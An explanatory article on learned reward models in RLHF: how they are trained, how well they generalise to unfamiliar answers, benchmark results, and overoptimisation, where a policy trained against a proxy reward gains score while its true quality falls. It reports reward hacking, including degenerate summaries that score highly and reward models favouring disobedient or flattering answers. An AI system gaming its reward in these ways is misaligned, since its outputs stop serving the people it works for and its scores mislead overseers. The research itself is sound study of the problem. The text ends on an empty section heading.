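# How well learned reward models generalise within the range of capabilities they were trained on, and where they fail

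## What is a learned reward model, and what is its capability range?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. It learns from examples in which people, or sometimes another AI system, have picked the better of two outputs. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system being trained is usually called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and training shifts that distribution.

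Developers use a learned score because nobody can write the real standard down as a formula. A person who cannot say exactly what makes a summary good can usually still tell which of two summaries is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and taught one simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can watch, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and a reward model trained on that feedback scored the rest.

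The result then depends on how well the network scores outputs that no person has judged. One view, which has no settled name or single author, is that reward models score reasonably well as long as the outputs resemble those of systems no more capable than the ones built so far, and become less reliable beyond that range.

### The training pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the small task of summarising a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They started with language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They then took four steps.

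1. For each post they collected summaries from several sources (the policy as it stood, the policy they had started from, the author's own summary, various baselines) and put them into pairs.
2. Hired labellers read the post and chose the better summary of each pair. The dataset that the team released holds 64,832 such choices. Pairs with labels of this kind are the preference data.
3. The team took a copy of the fine-tuned language model, added a new output layer that returns a single number, and adjusted the network until the summaries that the labellers had chosen tended to get the higher number. The result was the reward model.
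4. They optimised the policy against it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the summary as a whole, and PPO makes high-scoring choices of words more likely.

They could then sample from the new policy, collect more labels and repeat the process. Christiano and colleagues ran the same processes in parallel, training the reward model on new comparisons while the policy was still learning.

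The proxy reward is the number the reward model returns. The gold reward is the score from the standard the reward model is meant to imitate, which here is the labellers' judgement. People often disagree about which output is better. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so a reward model that matches a labeller 70% of the time may be about as good as the labels allow.

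### From comparisons to scores

Labellers supply choices, and the reward model has to return numbers. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

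Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the formula assign high probability to the labellers' choices. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.13 if the chosen summary scores 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. The model therefore receives a large penalty when it confidently disagrees with a label, even if the label was careless. To allow for careless labels, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference in scores.

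A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding any constant to all of those scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A rising score during training means that the reward model rates the policy's new outputs above its old ones, not that any of them are good.

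### How far the policy has moved

The standard measure of how far training has moved a policy is the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training eliminates half of the policy's old outputs (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest, the policy has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

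Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple β of this divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The optimal policy under this penalised objective gives each output its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores 1 point above another, its relative odds rise by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so small errors in the score matter a great deal at the lower value.

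Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the need for a separate reward model by inverting this formula. If the best policy is the old one reweighted by the reward, the ratio between the two policies gives the reward, up to a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. The developer puts that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the preference data, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

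A cruder way to optimise leaves the policy's parameters alone. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues gave its divergence from the original policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as the literature had assumed, the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them better. However large n becomes, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound comes close to the truth when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples, a condition that long answers usually meet and one-word answers do not.

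Best-of-n optimises gently because its KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised one PPO policy, which reached a divergence of 250. By the formula, best-of-n would need roughly 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence. The PPO policy's summaries were misspelled and repetitive, and many ended with some variant of "pls halp", though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post. KL divergence would not have revealed these faults, because it measures how far a policy has moved, not whether its summaries have become better or have become worse while scoring highly.

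### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward model in the summarisation project is scalar, meaning that it takes in text and outputs a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text, with or without written reasoning first. *CAMEL* (2026) describes how to get a probability from such a model, using the probability it assigns to answering "A" rather than "B". Developers can inspect written reasoning, but each extra token takes more compute to generate. Some developers skip the training and prompt an off-the-shelf language model to compare two answers, which *RightDiff* (2026) lists separately as LLM-as-a-judge.

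Generative reward models are large language models that can reason about an unfamiliar answer, while scalar reward models assign it a number. There is little evidence so far that the generative ones cope better with unfamiliar answers. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the best scalar model reached 69.97% accuracy on pairs and the best generative model 69.77%, although the scalar model had 8 billion parameters and the generative one 235 billion. The scalar model's rankings were also far more consistent (58% against 16%).

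### New prompts, new styles and better answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the outputs a reward model learned from and those it has to score. The literature commonly distinguishes two kinds. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses "prompt shift" for a change in the questions, and "response shift" for cases where the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different source. Response shift needs to be divided further when studying capability, because an answer can be unfamiliar in style or in quality.

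New prompts are the mildest change in the summarisation project. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, close to the 66.9% agreement among labellers themselves. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, likewise found reward models more sensitive to changes in responses than to changes in prompts. The choice of prompts still matters, however. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on the prompts used in policy training was a much better guide to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on a general benchmark.

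Unfamiliar styles produced odder errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward models scored summaries above deliberately worsened versions of them. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model preferred the altered version about two times in three. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller model. People can easily spot both flaws, so the errors don't tell us much about how difficult the task is. The preference data presumably contained few such summaries, so nothing constrained the scores the models gave them.

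Answers that are better or cleverer than any in the data raise a different problem. Suppose that an early summariser makes blatant mistakes, such as leaving out the point of the post or mentioning a sister who isn't in it. Labellers mark these down, the reward model learns to score them low, and the policy stops making them. The remaining errors are subtler. The summary might join two true facts with a "because" that the post does not support, or present a decision as settled when the author was only considering it. Such errors never decided a comparison in the preference data, because the summaries being compared had larger faults. The reward model still scores the new summaries, but it does so by extrapolating from comparisons about something else.

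Training has moved this policy outside the reward model's capability range, meaning the kinds and quality of output that the policies sampled for the preference data produce with appreciable probability. Prompts change when users or developers change them, whereas optimisation is meant to move the policy towards unfamiliar answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, states that accurate prediction on the distribution that supplied the training pairs does not guarantee accurate prediction on the distribution that the optimised policy induces. Selecting outputs by score also favours those that the reward model overrates. For example, if sixteen summaries are equally good and their scores differ only through error, best-of-16 keeps the most overrated one.

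### The claim in two forms

The weak form of the claim is that a reward model's scores are mostly right for policies no more capable than those sampled for its preference data. The strong form extends this to somewhat more capable policies. "Mostly right" has to mean that the scores match the labellers' judgments about as often as the labellers agree with each other.

The summarisation project provides a first test of the weak form. The table shows how often the larger reward model agreed with a labeller, and how often two labellers agreed with each other, on pairs of summaries from the same policy.

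| Policy that wrote both summaries | Reward model and labeller | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned only | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned only | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The labellers' agreement in the second column fell as far as the figures in the first, probably because the better policy's summaries were harder to tell apart (the last figure is also rough, with a standard error of about six points). This suggests that the drop in the first column doesn't show the reward model starting to fail as the policy improves. The policy may also still have been within the range, because by the end of the project the preference data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from earlier policies that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The capability range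 therefore extends beyond the starting policy, and it grows with each round of labels.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of answers to questions that have an answer key. While a small policy of 1.7 billion parameters trained against the judge for 100 steps, the judge's stated probabilities stayed close to the true rate of correct answers, and its average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This fits the weak form, but the pressure on the judge was light, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, and those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

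The strong form is harder to test, partly because there is no agreed measure of "somewhat more capable". KL divergence measures distance but not quality, and measuring quality takes the judgements that the reward model was supposed to replace. One experiment, in which labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, offers modest support. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher about 83% of the time, within two points of a separate group of human evaluators. It did worse when the edit made the summary shorter, preferring the edit less than two-thirds of the time, compared with about three-quarters for people. The reward model therefore recognised most improvements slightly beyond what the summariser had written, but people made those edits to improve the summaries, whereas training changes a policy's outputs in whatever way raises the score. A bias towards length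 that lowers accuracy on human edits by a few points is something the policy can exploit on every post.

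## How accurately do reward models judge unfamiliar answers?

The simplest way to test a reward model is to give it new pairs of answers with known labels and count how often it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This test doesn't involve training a policy, so the answers aren't selected for their ability to fool the reward model, and the result is its average accuracy on ordinary cases.

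How much accuracy a reward model loses depends heavily on the kind of change. In the tests below, translating the prompts into another language lowered accuracy by about two points, and translating or rewording the answers lowered it by six to nine. Accuracy fell close to chance when the instructions asked for something other than a typical good answer, and when a reward model trained on maths judged ordinary conversation.

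### New subjects and awkward instructions

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest of the early tests in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B on one set of answer pairs to act as a reward model, then tested it on a different set. They built 69 such shifts in eight categories. Six categories change the material drastically but aren't designed to mislead the reward model: the subject, the difficulty of the task, the quality of the answers, the context, the encoding (such as Spanish, or commas between the words) and how closely the task resembles ordinary internet text. The other two are designed to mislead it. One tests whether it favours human-like personas, such as a flatterer, and the other tests whether it relies on cues that happened to accompany good answers in training.

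Without traps, the reward model often did well. After training only on Python problems, it chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, while training on history questions would have given about 97%. After training on easy Raven's matrices (a kind of pattern puzzle), it reached 75% on much harder ones.

On the traps, however, a reward model trained on everyday instructions and exam questions often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also favoured accurate answers even when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that their reward models had learned to favour personas that resemble internet text instead of learning to judge whether an answer follows the instruction, though the two usually lead to the same choice.

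Average accuracy across all the shifts was 66%. In most cases, a few hundred training examples from the new set raised accuracy to nearly 100%, so the low average does not reflect a lack of ability.

Comparing the reward model with a crude baseline gives a clue to what it had learned. The baseline is the original language model, with no reward training, which judges a pair by picking the answer with lower perplexity (the text it predicts better). The fine-tuned reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of pairs, more often than it agreed with the correct labels. It also usually did badly on the shifts where the baseline did badly, with a correlation of 0.7 across the shifts.

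Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between how well favouring unsurprising text worked in training and how heavily the reward model relied on it. The shortcut's usefulness in training therefore seems to explain little of this reliance, even though the baseline picked the right answer in 78% of the training pairs for the trap-free shifts. They suggest instead that fine-tuning makes the reward model rely on features that were common in the text the language model was first trained on, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

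Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on the trap-free shifts but no better on the traps, and they repeated the baseline's mistakes more often. The models all date from 2023, and their range of sizes is too narrow to infer much about systems hundreds of times larger.

Clymer and colleagues kept 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark, also called GENIES. On these, standard fine-tuning beat guessing by only about 5 points. The best of the seven methods they tried scores an answer along a direction in the network's internal activations. It beat guessing by about 12 points, but did no better than chance, or barely better, on six of the 15 shifts. The team chose these shifts partly because standard fine-tuning failed on them, so the scores show how bad the failures can be but not how common they are.

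### Accuracy and confidence

A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers does less harm if its confidence also falls, because developers can then send the doubtful cases to a person. LeVine and colleagues tested whether confidence falls with accuracy, using the Reddit summaries from the summarisation project and a small open reward model called DeBERTa-v3-large. They made the prompts or the answers unfamiliar by translating them from English into French, Spanish and German.

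The model's confidence is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the answer the model scores higher. To measure calibration, the team sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy (chance: 50%) | Calibration error |
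|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the prompts removed about 9%. Calibration got worse only when the answers changed.

Translation tests only one degree of unfamiliarity, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced increasing numbers of words at random. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the reward model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text, though the team points out that the original labels may no longer hold for badly garbled answers. This pattern is unhelpful for policy training, because a policy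 that changes gradually produces slightly unfamiliar answers, on which the reward model is overconfident, before it produces very unfamiliar ones. However, random word changes poorly imitate how training changes a policy, and LeVine and colleagues do not claim that these changes represent any real shift.

They also tried to detect unfamiliar answers from the scores alone, by checking whether both answers in a pair scored unusually low. Given one familiar and one translated example, this method told them apart 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its theoretical weakness is that the loss function doesn't tie low scores to unfamiliar answers, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

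Another result is consistent with those from the trap questions in GENIES. Even when the prompts were entirely random words, accuracy fell less than the team expected. The reward model must have been judging the summaries with little regard for the posts they were meant to summarise.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO produces a reward model as a by-product, because a score can be calculated from the ratio of an answer's probabilities after and before training. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and use "explicit" for the ordinary kind, which has its own output layer.

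*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, they were evenly matched, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of comparisons. Across five shifted settings, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. These modest but consistent losses appeared both when the prompts changed and when a different language model wrote the answers.

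Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to the way each kind of model learns from a single pair. A language model converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, which captures much of their meaning. If only the output layer is trained, one training step changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

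h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the hidden representation and the dot is the inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up. The score rises if the new answer resembles the chosen one in meaning more than it resembles the rejected one, whatever words it uses.

For an implicit model, the change also depends on the individual tokens. Where the new answer and the chosen answer contain the same token, the effect is similar to that in the explicit model. Where the tokens differ, the effect can be reversed, most likely when either token would have fitted in the same place. This is because an implicit model's scores are computed from token probabilities, and making one token more probable can make its alternatives less probable, as when training the model to prefer "Yes" lowers the probability of "Certainly".

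Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. Suppose the hidden representations stay fixed and every training answer is one token long. An implicit model's accuracy is then at most 50% on answers made of tokens it has not seen, but an explicit model can rank those answers correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad.

They then tested the idea on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit reward models, built on four small language models, to prefer agreement. Both kinds scored 100% on the original answers. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. The implicit models almost always preferred the answers that disagreed, as the competition between words would predict.

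Results on real preference data were less extreme. The next table shows average accuracy for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a dataset of general chat, and RewardMATH consists of solutions to maths problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
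| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different set of maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row supports the explanation most strongly. The subject is still maths and only the form of the solutions differs, yet the implicit models fall to chance while the explicit ones lose no accuracy. In the third row, by contrast, the subject changes and the implicit models are ahead by 10 points. The earlier comparison found explicit models almost always better on unfamiliar datasets, but those datasets contained chat, summaries and answers to questions, with no dedicated maths or code. Explicit models therefore seem to be better at handling new wording, but nobody has shown that they are better at handling new subjects.

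Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route.

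The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with GENIES, where training on Python carried over well to history. The difference may come from the answer pairs. GENIES paired unambiguously good answers with unambiguously bad ones, which a model could tell apart with a general sense of what a competent answer looks like. That sense would not be enough for UltraFeedback, whose pairs are so close that even explicit models trained on that dataset reach only 75%.

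### Reward models on recent benchmarks

For some time the standard test was *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a good and a bad answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. Most of its prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. The reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%.

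Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Some of that drop comes from the new format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones. A model that wins each of those comparisons 90% of the time will win all three only about 73% of the time, if its errors are independent. Developers also seem to have tuned their models to the old benchmark, since scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for outside models than for those Malik and colleagues trained.

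The next table gives results for four of the strongest models listed, all from 2025 or earlier. The first is a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the others are language models used as judges.

| Model | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 87.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
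| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |

All of these reward models do worst on precise instructions, which add a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to an ordinary request. A short program can check such a constraint without error. The same models are good at rejecting answers that wander off the topic, so they respond mostly to the prompt's subject and much less to its exact demands.

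Benchmark scores help predict how well a reward model will choose among existing answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests. The quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87, but the score was a much poorer guide to which reward model would train the best policy.

*RMGAP* isolates the role of the prompt. Each item has four answers to the same question in different styles, and four prompts, each written so that a different answer is the right one. In an item on armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Because the four answers are the same for every prompt, a reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the right answer from all four exactly 25% of the time, and from a pair exactly 50% of the time.

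The best of the 24 reward models tested picked the right answer 49.3% of the time. An explicit reward model built on Tulu 3, an open language model, scored 39.3%, and the implicit reward model from the DPO version of Tulu 3 scored 31.1%. On pairs, the two scored 62.7% and 55.4%. The DPO version was not much better than a judge that ignores the prompt. This also casts doubt on RMGAP's measure of consistency, the share of items on which a model ranks the four answers identically when the prompt is reworded, because a judge that ignores the prompt would score 100%. The two DPO models scored 59% and 56% on consistency, about as well as the most accurate scalar model, but this may be partly because their rankings depend too little on the prompt.

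Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in RMGAP, so results might differ for real users' requests. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether reward models can recognise better answers, because the four answers are meant to differ only in style.

### Harder questions and better answers

A policy could translate, paraphrase or restyle its answers without becoming more capable. Two categories in GENIES come closer to testing a change in capability. In the quality category, the reward model is trained to tell poor answers from worse ones and is then tested on better ones. In the training pairs for code, for example, even the preferred program contains a bug, and the rejected one contains four or more. In the difficulty category, the reward model is trained on easy tasks and tested on hard ones, where fewer people could judge the answers.

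The results were mixed, with one of the three quality shifts and two of the six difficulty shifts among the 15 hardest. The quality shift that failed used everyday instructions, the case closest to how developers use reward models. The reward model had learned to tell bad answers from worse ones, but it did not reliably pick the better of two good answers. Clymer and colleagues treat these shifts as an analogy for judging superhuman answers, though people could still do every task in their collection.

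A reward model's accuracy on hard questions also depends on the language model it is built on. In maths, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths for its size, outperformed reward models ten times larger built on Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models with no reward training. Across eight open models, the score on a standard maths test correlated at 0.83 with accuracy in judging other models' solutions. Eight models from two families give only a rough estimate (a 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to nearly 1), but Gemini 2.5 Pro also fits the pattern, as it led the Skywork reward model by 12 points on maths and trailed it in every other column of the table above. Preference data from weak policies may therefore limit a reward model less in maths, where a strong base model can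 work out whether an answer is right, than in tasks judged by human taste, where the labels are the only guide.

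## How far can a policy be optimised against a fixed reward model?

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show what happens once training starts to favour answers that the reward model overrates. To measure this, researchers train a policy towards higher and higher reward model scores and repeatedly check its answers against the standard the reward model is meant to approximate. If human judges do the checking, this takes a huge number of labels, because the results change very little from one check to the next.

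Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose scores they treated as the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then used best-of-n or PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these proxies, without updating the proxy.

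The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation. Two formulas then fitted the gold reward well:

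best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

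With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 1.25 standard deviations at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Going on to 60,000 samples lowers the gain only to 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. A worse reward model, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, peaks at a gain of 0.25 after about six samples, and by about 150 samples the policy is no better than when it started. The number of samples best-of-n can safely use therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reward model.

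Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. It can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and they settled on it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

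Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34.

Reinforcement learning reached both its peak and its decline in gold reward at much larger KL divergences than best-of-n did. This is because best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's own answers, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one, and some of the resulting change in the policy is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked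 much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error alone does not necessarily make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy reward then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is, on average, a gain in gold reward. The gold reward keeps rising as the proxy reward rises, but more slowly.

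Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They take a to reflect the loss due to noise, and b to reflect failures outside the training distribution. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

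Best-of-n can leave the training distribution even though every candidate comes from the starting policy. The winner out of 60,000 is a kind of answer that the starting policy produces about once in 60,000 attempts. With 90,000 labelled pairs spread over many prompts, the reward model has probably seen almost nothing like it. Such an answer lies outside the capability range the reward model was trained on.

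Noise can also cause a decline if it is larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for questions that have a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. At small n the averages decide this contest, but at large n the spreads do, because extreme scores come from whichever group varies more. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, and correct answers have the higher mean but the smaller spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

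n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, that happens at about 3,000 samples. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about seven. So a reward model can score correct answers higher on average, and rank most pairs correctly, but still make best-of-n favour wrong answers after only a handful of samples.

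The effect of a reward model's errors depends on which outputs it misjudges as well as on how large the errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example of two proxies with the same largest error. The first overrates low-quality outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. As optimisation increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Staying close to the starting policy protects only against the first kind of error.

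Under best-of-n, the gold reward can rise as n grows, fall, and then rise again. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score, 0 from there to the 99.999th, 1 above that, and 0 for everything below the 90th. Best-of-100 then earns about 0.91, best-of-10,000 about 0.10, and best-of-1,000,000 nearly 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that rules out a second turn for any bounded gold reward, but the theorem is too general as stated. Its conclusion does hold if the gold reward, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once, which seems a reasonable assumption for many reward models.

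Finding the peak is a separate problem, because the proxy reward does not show where it is. Khalaf and colleagues' method needs gold scores for a sample of answers. Yano and colleagues try to avoid labels by fitting two bell curves to the proxy scores and treating the higher-scoring one as the correct answers. That assumption is least safe when the reward model is poor, which is when developers most need to find the peak.

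### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, so they could predict the peak gold reward for a given size. For reinforcement learning, however, a single value of a fitted all the reward models, and only b fell as they grew.

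Small reductions in b have a large effect on the peak there, because it depends exponentially on b. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 0.90. Cutting b by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to 35 nats and raises the gain to 1.07.

More data also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and training on them four times reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be specific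 to their setup.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If it holds, developers could estimate a reward model's robustness before training any policy against it, at least when the reward models are from the same family and the pairs are from the same policy.

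Stiennon and colleagues had used a KL penalty partly to keep the policy near familiar outputs. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier along it. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no measurable advantage in gold reward. In this setup the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as ending training early, and developers would still need gold labels to know where to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on their training settings. PPO already limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

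### Training without a separate reward model

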